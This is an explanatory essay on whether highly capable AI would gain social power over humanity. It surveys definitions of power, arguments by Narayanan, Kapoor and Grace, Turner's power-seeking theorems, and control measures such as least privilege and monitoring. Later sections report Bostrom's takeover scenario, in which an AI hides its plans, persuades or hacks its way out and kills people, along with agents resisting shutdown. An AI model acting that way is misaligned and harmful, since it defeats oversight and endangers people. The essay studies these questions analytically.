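# Capability versus power: could a highly capable AI agent gain the social power to dominate humanity?

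## What capability, power and control mean

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control over the world. Their arguments differ a good deal in detail, but many of them contain the same inference: AI systems may become far more capable than people, and systems far more capable than people could come to dominate them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, drew this inference as a causal chain in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It has two steps:

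rising capability → AI systems with great power → loss of human control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may rise indefinitely. They disagree with people who expect vastly superhuman AI about which arrow can be blocked. Those people tend to doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they work on the second arrow and try to make powerful systems act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first arrow, from capability to power.

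Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, work with longer chains, but their main rule also applies to the short one. Each link needs its own argument, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. They also describe how people could lose control without any seizure of power. People hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their influence over events, and end up with no realistic way to regain it.

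### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can do once somebody gives it a task, access and resources. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, links the word to performance "in specific conditions". When an AI model takes a programming test, the testers set those conditions by providing the computer, the files, permission to change the files and a definition of success. The score measures what the model does with these, not whether it could have obtained the computer itself.

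Power is the ability to change one's surroundings as one wishes. Capability helps, but power also depends on resources, position and what other people are willing to do. For example, an adviser might quickly see what is wrong with a budget, a treaty or a battle plan, and be able to run a ministry better than anyone else. She is highly capable, but if she has no office, money or followers, she can change about as much of the world as any other private citizen.

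Most of what the adviser lacks is social power, the part of power that works through other people. It includes authority, trust, money, law, organisation and force. Money counts because it is worth only what others will do for it, and force counts because an army has so far been a large number of people following orders.

### Power to and power over

Political theorists disagree about what power is, and one of their disagreements bears directly on AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sorts the classic definitions into two groups. Some define power as power *to*, the ability to get things done, and others as power *over*, the ability to get others to comply. Thomas Hobbes took the first view, defining power as a person's present means to some future good. Hanna Pitkin supports this view with the word's history, since the French *pouvoir* and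 the Latin *potere* both mean "to be able".

In the classic statement of power over, the sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that someone, in dealings with others, can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The full definition, quoted on the website Social Theory Applied, adds that this chance counts "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Someone therefore has power whether others comply because of law, wages, fear or charm.

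The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a looser test that doesn't mention resistance: A has power over B if A can get B to do things B otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a president starts taking the adviser's calls and does whatever she recommends. She now has power over the president by Dahl's test, but by Weber's test she has it only if she could still get her way when the president disagreed. If the president could simply stop answering her calls, she doesn't have that power. The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose recommendations officials always follow. By Weber's test, whether it has power over them depends on whether they could still refuse.

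Some theorists, including Amy Allen and Steven Lukes, treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the word "power" has two meanings that nobody should try to merge.

For AI, the distinction matters most at the second arrow. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales observes that one person can gain "power to" without anyone else losing out. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more, and so can the patients. "Power over" is always exercised over someone, but that person may be content with it. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who runs the players' training with their consent and for their good. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over people.

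When writers on AI risk predict that AI systems will seek power, they generally mean "power to", such as money and technology, which help with almost any goal. Bales therefore calls the short argument "AI systems will gain power, therefore people will lose it" invalid, because it changes the meaning of "power" halfway through. Bales does not dismiss the worry, however. A longer argument could supply the missing steps, for instance by showing that the systems would take resources people need, or would use their wealth and technology to make people obey.

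### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting in the world, for example by running software, sending messages or spending money. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a common way to build one. A person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, other software carries it out, and the plan changes as results come in. The adviser resembles a language model on its own as long as she only answers questions, but she would resemble an agent if she had a bank account and an assignment.

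A superintelligence would be an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would be well beyond "artificial general intelligence", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all such tasks. Both terms describe only capability, so an AI could be a superintelligence even on a disconnected computer in a locked room.

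A system is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) compares definitions that differ on whether the goals or the behaviour are misaligned. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view. Joe Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and arises from problems with the system's objectives. On either definition, misalignment comes in degrees, and slight misalignment occurs easily. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

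The best-known example of extreme misalignment is the paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is an imaginary AI agent whose only final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake) is to make as many paperclips as possible. With enough power, it would turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

Control is people's continuing ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly describes loss of control as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

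*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that definitions of this sort are wrong to start from command over a machine, which is at best a means to what people ultimately want, such as food, shelter and an enjoyable life. It instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition separates two losses that other writers treat as one, losing control of an AI system and losing the ability to shape the world. According to the paper, writers often imply that the first leads to the second without making clear how. Either can happen without the other. A company might lose track of a program that then does nothing much. And when people swamp the courts with fake evidence made by AI, the courts lose some control over their own work, although no AI system has gained any.

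Takeover is the extreme outcome, in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back. Bales uses the word more narrowly, for cases where the systems actively seize power. But people could also bring about the same outcome by giving power away, and whether they can take it back matters more than how the systems got it. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with every realistic means of restoring that influence. They add that people might survive this, and even prosper materially.

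Bales distinguishes domination from incapacitation, where people can no longer build flourishing lives from day to day, and disenfranchisement, where humanity has no influence on where civilisation goes. People could be disenfranchised and still live comfortably.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Many authors write "intelligence" where the chain has "capability", which causes much confusion. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) condensed many older definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it among the leading candidates.

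Read as ordinary English, this definition makes power part of intelligence, because an agent with an army can achieve its goals in more places than the same agent without one. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls offering a similar definition in conversation and being told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. On this reading, the adviser has little intelligence before her appointment and a great deal after it. Legg and Hutter noticed a related problem with tests for animals. If success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

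If "intelligence" means the ability to get one's way in the world, the first arrow, from intelligence to power, is true by definition, because having more power amounts to being better at getting one's way. The inference is valid but uninformative. In particular, it doesn't show whether a machine that is superb at mathematics and programming would count as intelligent in this sense.

The other meaning is skill at solving problems. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts who called intelligence "a very general mental capability" and listed reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience among its parts. The adviser has a great deal of all these abilities. Under this meaning, whether they would bring her power is a real question, and anyone who thinks they would has to explain how she gets from her desk to the ministry. It's easy to switch between the two meanings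 without noticing. People start with evidence that machines are getting better at solving problems and conclude that machines will be better at getting their way.

In fairness to Legg and Hutter, the trouble is in their sentence much more than in their mathematics. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment is μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it, up to a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every such environment whose rules a computer could calculate. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one complicated environment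 and is useless nearly everywhere else.

An agent's office, bank balance and friends are part of μ, not π. The adviser therefore scores the same in a prison cell as in a palace, since the sum already covers both. Legg and Hutter also use an example to distinguish intelligence from success. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each; "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, even though a player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and live.

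Researchers have a formula for power as well, and it is close to a mirror image. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose model Thorstad sets out, define the power that an agent has in a situation s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, representing a goal the agent might have, and E averages over many such goals. V*(s) is the reward the agent could get by acting optimally from s onward. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting situation, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

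Turner and colleagues' formula assumes perfect play, so an agent's score depends on its position, not its skill. The adviser's appointment increases her power by this measure but doesn't change her intelligence by Legg and Hutter's. The formula includes other people only as features of the situation, so it measures "power to", and a high score doesn't show whether anyone has to obey the agent.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a paper on large language models, refers to capability under a stated test rather than "intelligence", arguing that the latter has no agreed definition and can lead to "tautological conclusions". Narayanan and Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power, and hold that power is what matters for AI's effects on the world.

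## The case that intelligence does not bring power by itself

People who reject the step from capability to power get there by different routes. Narayanan and Kapoor study how societies take up new technologies. Patel was trying to define intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker dislikes the way people who fear AI talk about intelligence, and Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, went looking for holes in an argument that Grace takes seriously. None of them lays out the whole case in one place, but put together it runs roughly like this:

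1. What matters about AI is power. Intelligence matters only so far as it brings power.
2. People became powerful by building up knowledge and tools and by working together. Their biology barely changed in the meantime.
3. AI is another of those tools. The fair comparison is therefore between AI acting alone and people using AI, and AI alone will not be far ahead.
4. Much of anyone's power consists of things that other people grant, such as authority, trust, money and legal rights. A machine cannot get these just by improving its own design.
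5. People can refuse to grant them to AI systems, and will often have good reason to refuse.

If this is right, AI systems can keep getting more capable without dominating anyone, and society should put much of its effort into preventing them from gaining power.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Someone who expects an AI takeover can accept the first two premises, which are mostly about history. The last two depend on people's ability to refuse to give AI money and authority. If AI acting alone were far more capable than people with all their tools, it might persuade them, fool their tests or break into their bank accounts, and it would hardly matter that people normally grant money and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less concede this when they call the problem of control "much more tractable" on the condition that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people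 with AI assistance.

### Where human power came from

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and technology. Modern people can alter the planet's climate and their distant ancestors could not, although the two differ very little in body or brain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to the scale often used in popular accounts of superintelligence, which places animals at the bottom, people above them and self-improving AI far above people. They write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people without technology.

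Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses two imaginary people to argue that intelligence does not bring power by itself. Alice is a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob has electronics, banks and instant messaging, and can order drinks from overseas. Intelligence probably produced much of what Bob enjoys, but it was other people's intelligence, accumulated over a very long time. An AI that was only as clever as one person, and cut off from what others had built, would have about as little power as Alice.

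An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person would not achieve much more by itself than a person would. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as gifted as John von Neumann among them. Grace thinks that people who picture a slightly superhuman machine inventing better weapons by itself are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do, and so overestimate the machine by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

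That factor shrinks if there are a hundred thousand machines. Grace says that AI systems that add up to slightly more than one von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while AI systems that match a million human civilisations probably can. The usual argument for takeover leaves out the empirical question of how much machine thinking there will be and how much of it will serve the machines' own aims.

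History is good evidence that intelligence by itself brings little power, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI system that has already absorbed humanity's recorded knowledge. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing such knowledge and at coordinating with one another, the abilities that made people powerful. If so, crediting human success to culture rather than individual intelligence gives little reason to think AI is less dangerous.

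### People using AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people "acting with the help of AI". They think people are unusually good at absorbing other intelligences into their own. They concede that this fails in chess, which rewards long, fast calculation, so a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they expect few real tasks to resemble chess. When a job demands superhuman speed, as running a nuclear reactor does, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people stay in charge of the plant. In many other tasks, luck limits how well anyone can do, and they think trained people are already near that limit. Their two examples are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

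Software engineering lends the premise some support. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) splits a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. AI has reduced the work of writing, which was only about a third of the job, and the other two parts have, if anything, grown. Narayanan compares the engineer to a crane operator, who stays in control while the crane does the heavy lifting. This evidence describes the work today, and leaves open whether AI will also learn to decide what to build.

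A more basic difficulty is that a person using AI is only as strong as the AI is helpful. In chess the machine supplies nearly all the skill, so a player whose machine was secretly helping the opponent would probably lose. If AI came to supply most of the skill in work generally, people using AI would keep up with AI only if their own AI was really helping them, so the comparison would depend on alignment after all.

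Grace has a version of the argument that partly avoids this. It compares AI agents with people who use AI *tools*, systems that think on request but pursue no goal. Agents would still have some advantages. Equally capable tools might be impossible to build, and an agent keeps the final goal in view at every step and loses no time passing work back and forth. Grace expects the lost time to matter mainly in small, quick tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anybody can fetch a calculator before a large financial decision. People with tools might therefore stay close behind agents in big one-off jobs such as advanced science. Grace would expect agents to keep a substantial lead in fast dealings with people and in strategic situations that change quickly, which is worrying because a struggle for power could easily involve both.

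In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan describes the matter as a race between people with AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can win, but says this might become impossible in some distant future. His position is more modest, and probably better, than the claim that AI can't get ahead in any useful sense.

### Pinker and Alexander on what intelligence is

Pinker disputes the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity of which a machine could have far more than people. He wrote *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) in reply to a challenge to a public debate from Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In one of that scenario's endings, a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. In a follow-up essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping people out at between one in five and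 one in three.

Pinker objects that any intelligence, natural or artificial, is a mechanism suited to some problems and not others, so excelling at one thing doesn't make it excel at everything. He adds that it needs knowledge of the world, which only observation and experiment can supply. He has held the first view for some time. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling the idea of general intelligence "incoherent" and predicting that people will probably always have "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others".

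Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that none of this needs deep philosophy. GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has given a good reason why it should stop just below human ability, so machines will surpass humans at some point.

Alexander draws on psychology to answer the objection that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and they also appear in AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

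Alexander has the stronger argument here, and the record supports him. In 2022 he and Pinker disagreed about whether larger models would stop making the silly mistakes of GPT-3, which could fail to add one trophy to two. In his letter *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more ...*, Pinker answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and added that success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence anyway. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

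Mathematics is also the kind of field where Grace's comparison with the Manhattan Project fails, because ordinary mathematicians, however many there are, cannot solve problems that are too hard for the best ones. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty nine, the first AI to solve a problem of difficulty ten has overtaken everyone at once.

But Alexander's argument covers only how capable machines can become, up to being more intelligent than people. Someone could accept all of it and still ask how the machine gets an army. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a pastiche in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) credits Pinker for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and asks a good question about Alexander's claim that AI will be smarter than people: "Smarter at what?" A common factor in translation, sonnets and forecasting makes it more likely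 that the answer will include the skills of a politician or a general, but does not prove that it will.

Pinker's point about experiment also holds up better than the point about mechanisms. Narayanan's keynote gives the example of new medicines, whose clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Thinking harder doesn't make patients respond sooner. No machine will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead either, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom" and points out that it varies enormously from task to task. A superintelligence could not play noughts and crosses much better than people do, and could do little to improve the fork. Grace still guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall.

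Small advantages can matter a lot in a contest, because winning requires only being better than the opponent. An AI that predicts the world badly may still predict it better than people do, so limits on knowledge hold it back less in a struggle against people than in a joint effort with them to cure cancer.

### Authority, trust and money

Patel argues that power in the real world mostly comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and it gives the president a lot of authority. Games such as Go and Diplomacy leave this out and reward little besides strategic reasoning. Patel thinks they have given people the wrong picture of how anyone comes to rule.

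Patel doesn't say that a machine could never have a politician's gifts. Whatever skills and drives make a president effective could exist in a digital mind. But developers are currently making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as programming, and skill at those has only a loose connection with power. (How loose it has been among people is a question for the historical evidence.)

Grace adds that a person's power depends heavily on whether others employ, pay and listen to that person, and on what the law allows. AI systems could lack a citizen's rights even if they know as much as a citizen does. They also don't need wages to make them work, so the proceeds will probably go to their owners. An AI that writes advertisements might use them to gain a little influence of its own, but it won't build up a fortune that way. Hiring an AI system is also risky if nobody can verify its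 goals, so where trust matters, employers may prefer people with simpler tools even if the system is a little better at the job.

These arguments work better against the scenario of a lone machine scheming to gain power than against Patel's forecast that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways. Such a firm would have money, contracts and people who depend on it, without needing to outwit anybody. Grace also allows that AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else changes. In one future Grace imagines, AI systems can't vote or own property but speak very movingly, so there is a constant risk that people will hand them power because they claim to be an oppressed minority.

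A highly capable AI might not try to take control at all. Grace argues that most goals give little reason to. Taking over the universe would help someone find romance, but it would require enormous effort, and there are better ways to find a partner. Similarly, an AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might just sell people far too many products. Takeover would presumably require less effort from a superintelligence than from a human, but nobody knows how much less. Grace also doubts that AI systems will pursue goals as single-mindedly, or for as long, as the takeover argument requires.

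Grace objects that the argument for AI takeover would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. By the same reasoning they should destroy the world, yet people generally treat them as a manageable problem. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why. Grace suggests that corporations may be less dangerous because they consist of people, who can rein them in, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. The first reason seems important, since a corporation that decided to exterminate humanity would need its employees to cooperate, and an AI agent wouldn't have employees in that sense. The comparison therefore shows a gap in the argument for takeover, though its defenders may be able to fill it.

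Grace concludes that enough of these gaps might be filled in ways that point to danger to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Keeping power out of the machine's hands

If an AI's power comes from what people grant it, people can protect themselves by being careful about what they grant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI therefore can't remove those limits by redesigning itself.

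Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists ways to maintain such limits, most of them from older branches of engineering. The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Designers can make its actions reversible, auditors can inspect it, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before they trust it with major ones.

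Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is useful but should not be the only defence. One reason is misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft without any information about the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe such defences would also help against misaligned AI.

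They also don't want a person to approve every action. A reviewer with thousands of decisions to approve stops checking them properly, or else the company loses business to a less scrupulous competitor. But the same competitor might also skip the audits. They answer that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can deal with the cases the market doesn't. Self-driving cars support this view. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They give social media as a counterexample, because its harms were hard to trace to any one product, competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

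The largest omission is military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That is a fair limit for an essay, but it leaves a large gap in the general argument, because an army that fears losing to a faster opponent has an unusually strong motive to give machines authority over weapons. Even if the argument is right everywhere else, it doesn't cover the military, which is the institution best able to overpower all the others.

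Being wrong would also be harmful, because the remedies conflict. Guarding against a superintelligence may require a few trusted parties to control the technology tightly, while guarding against ordinary abuses of power requires spreading it widely, including by releasing models for anyone to run. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading it, but acknowledge that this could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if one ever exists.

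### The argument in 2026

The most recent statement of this view is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote to announce a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They see alignment as only one of many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

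They also criticise people who treat every existing institution as unchangeable. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know whether testing can be made faster. This is in some tension with the rest of their case, because obstacles that slow AI down help keep people in charge. Presumably they would remove some obstacles and defend others. Narayanan would certainly defend those that keep AI systems from owning companies and hiring and firing people. In his conference keynote, he called a future in which AI systems do these things "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government.

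The biggest development concerns AI that improves AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve its own capabilities. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote a note responding to a chart in which the AI company Anthropic tracked how far it had automated its own research. He saw no sign of an imminent intelligence explosion. He expected people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and he thought this "human bottleneck" was good because it kept them involved enough to oversee the process. But he wrote that the balance "can break" in a fully closed loop, where AI builds its successors without people. He would prefer governments to regulate that loop rather than limit computing power or superintelligence as such. He also welcomed a statement from OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done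 safely.

He still holds that the limits on AI's power are external, and he still doubts, for the same reason as before, that self-improvement would necessarily produce a superintelligence. He now singles out the danger that people would lose their place in the process, and with it their understanding of the systems they are supposed to limit. Drug regulators and courts can't make up for that loss because they stand outside the laboratory. Inside the laboratory, the limit external to the AI is the staff, and a company can decide on its own to remove them from the process.

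## The case that a capable enough AI would gain power

People who expect an AI takeover seldom deny that authority and money come from other people. They think a capable enough agent would get people to hand these over, or would find ways to do without them. Their argument makes three claims, and a takeover needs all of them:

1. The agent would want power.
2. It could turn its skill into power, starting with very little.
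3. It could keep that power when people tried to take it back.

Wanting power, gaining it and keeping it don't always go together. Many people want power and never get any, and some revolutionary governments have won cities and countries and lost them within months.

### Why an agent would want power

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only as a means to something else. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any other goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Staying switched on is the clearest example, since a robot that is switched off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Money, information and computing power also help with most goals, so an agent might seek them even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

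Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and their formula scores each state by its average optimal value, or how well a perfect player could do from there across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is again the best total reward from s onward, and γ the weight on later rewards.

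A small example shows how the formula works. An agent can go left or right. Left leads to a dead end, A, where it stays forever. Right leads to a hub, from which it must move to B, C or D and stay there forever. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

At the dead end the agent collects R(A) at every step. Because γ shrinks each later reward, the total comes to R(A) / (1 − γ). Subtracting the first R(A) leaves R(A) × γ / (1 − γ), and the fraction at the front of the formula cancels everything except R(A). At the hub the same cancelling leaves the highest of three rewards, because the agent goes wherever the reward is best. On average, three random points divide the stretch from 0 to 1 into four equal parts, so the highest lies at 3/4:

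Power(dead end) = E[R(A)] = 1/2

Power(hub) = E[max(R(B), R(C), R(D))] = 3/4

The hub therefore gives the agent more power. A far-sighted agent, with γ very close to 1, can ignore the single step it spends there and consider only where it ends up. It goes right unless A happens to have the highest reward of the four end states. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. (That 3/4 is a share of goals and the earlier one is an average reward. They happen to be equal here.)

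The result doesn't depend on uniform rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the highest reward beyond the hub. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for far-sighted agents. Roughly, if one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score. Being switched off is also a dead end, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off, "if physically possible".

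Whether that condition holds would depend on the AI's capability, but the theorem assumes that it holds. In the example, the agent already has a way to reach the hub. An AI that could take over a country would have different options from one that couldn't, and the theorem doesn't show which options a real AI would have.

The assumption of perfect play also has the odd implication that everyone who buys a ticket for next week's lottery has the power to win, since some choice of numbers will win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. They imagine five end states, two of which can each be reached only by one action among an astronomical number. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing can expect a reward of 1/2. Once it has found the three easy end states it can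 expect 3/4, and if it ever found the other two it could expect 5/6.

Capability brings power here, but only as much as the agent's position allows. A cleverer adviser is more likely to find a sequence of phone calls that would take her from her desk to the ministry, but only if such a sequence exists. Much of the dispute about AI takeover is over whether an AI would have a comparable route to power.

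Gaining power may not be worthwhile for an AI even when it can. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3. Moving to the higher-power state is optimal for only a third of reward functions. They also acknowledge that developers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random, and that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others.

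Tarsney gets a similar result with weaker assumptions. He uses decision trees, in which an agent chooses between branches and chance partly determines what follows. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one branch offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. If the branch widens the range in every direction, as extra money roughly would, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it.

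Real choices are rarely so simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice. In an example with four possible outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. The other branch lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster should take the first branch and rule out the disaster, because its chance of a good result is then 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals couldn't say which branch it would choose.

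The main exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents would do in a world like today's, where nobody is close to having absolute power and seeking it is risky.

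The claim that an AI would want power therefore depends partly on the claim that it could get it, although people often argue for the first before considering the second. The case for wanting power is strongest if the AI could already get nearly all of it. Tarsney also offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. Developers might give these systems goals that make power unattractive to them, or that would make them harmless if they had it.

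### From skill to power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" means much, since nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some differences in intelligence are clear even without such a scale. They borrow a joke from a paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same objections to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size also has many dimensions, so it's unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

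This seems right, and "superintelligence" is as usable a word as "larger". But defining the word doesn't show that a superintelligence would gain power over people, just as people can fly a jumbo jet even though it is larger than they are. The AI Futures Project addresses power more directly when it says that AI companies with a superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". That assumes greater intelligence can move a bureaucracy, which Narayanan and Kapoor would question.

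Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains the step much more fully. It lists six "cognitive superpowers", tasks at which a superintelligence would greatly excel: improving AI, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, people build a "seed" AI that at first needs their help to improve. Eventually it becomes better at designing AI than they are, improves itself rapidly and acquires the other five superpowers. It then makes a long-term plan and conceals it. It behaves well, persuades its keepers to give it internet access or hacks its way out, and quietly gathers resources. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps by killing everyone with weapons it has designed.

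This story depends mostly on self-improvement, which gives the AI all its other skills. Bostrom has to assume that self-improvement continues until the AI is far ahead of everyone, but the AI might run out of easy improvements or have to wait for experiments. He also has to assume that the skills work on people who may be suspicious. Even an AI that manipulates people better than any human ever has could fail to persuade a keeper who has been told to ignore everything it says.

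Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can predict who will win a contest without predicting how. Someone who plays the chess program Stockfish can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. They also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed what the weapons on the Spanish ships would do. A superintelligence might likewise use technology that people don't know is possible, so they think nobody should feel safe merely because they can't imagine how it would win.

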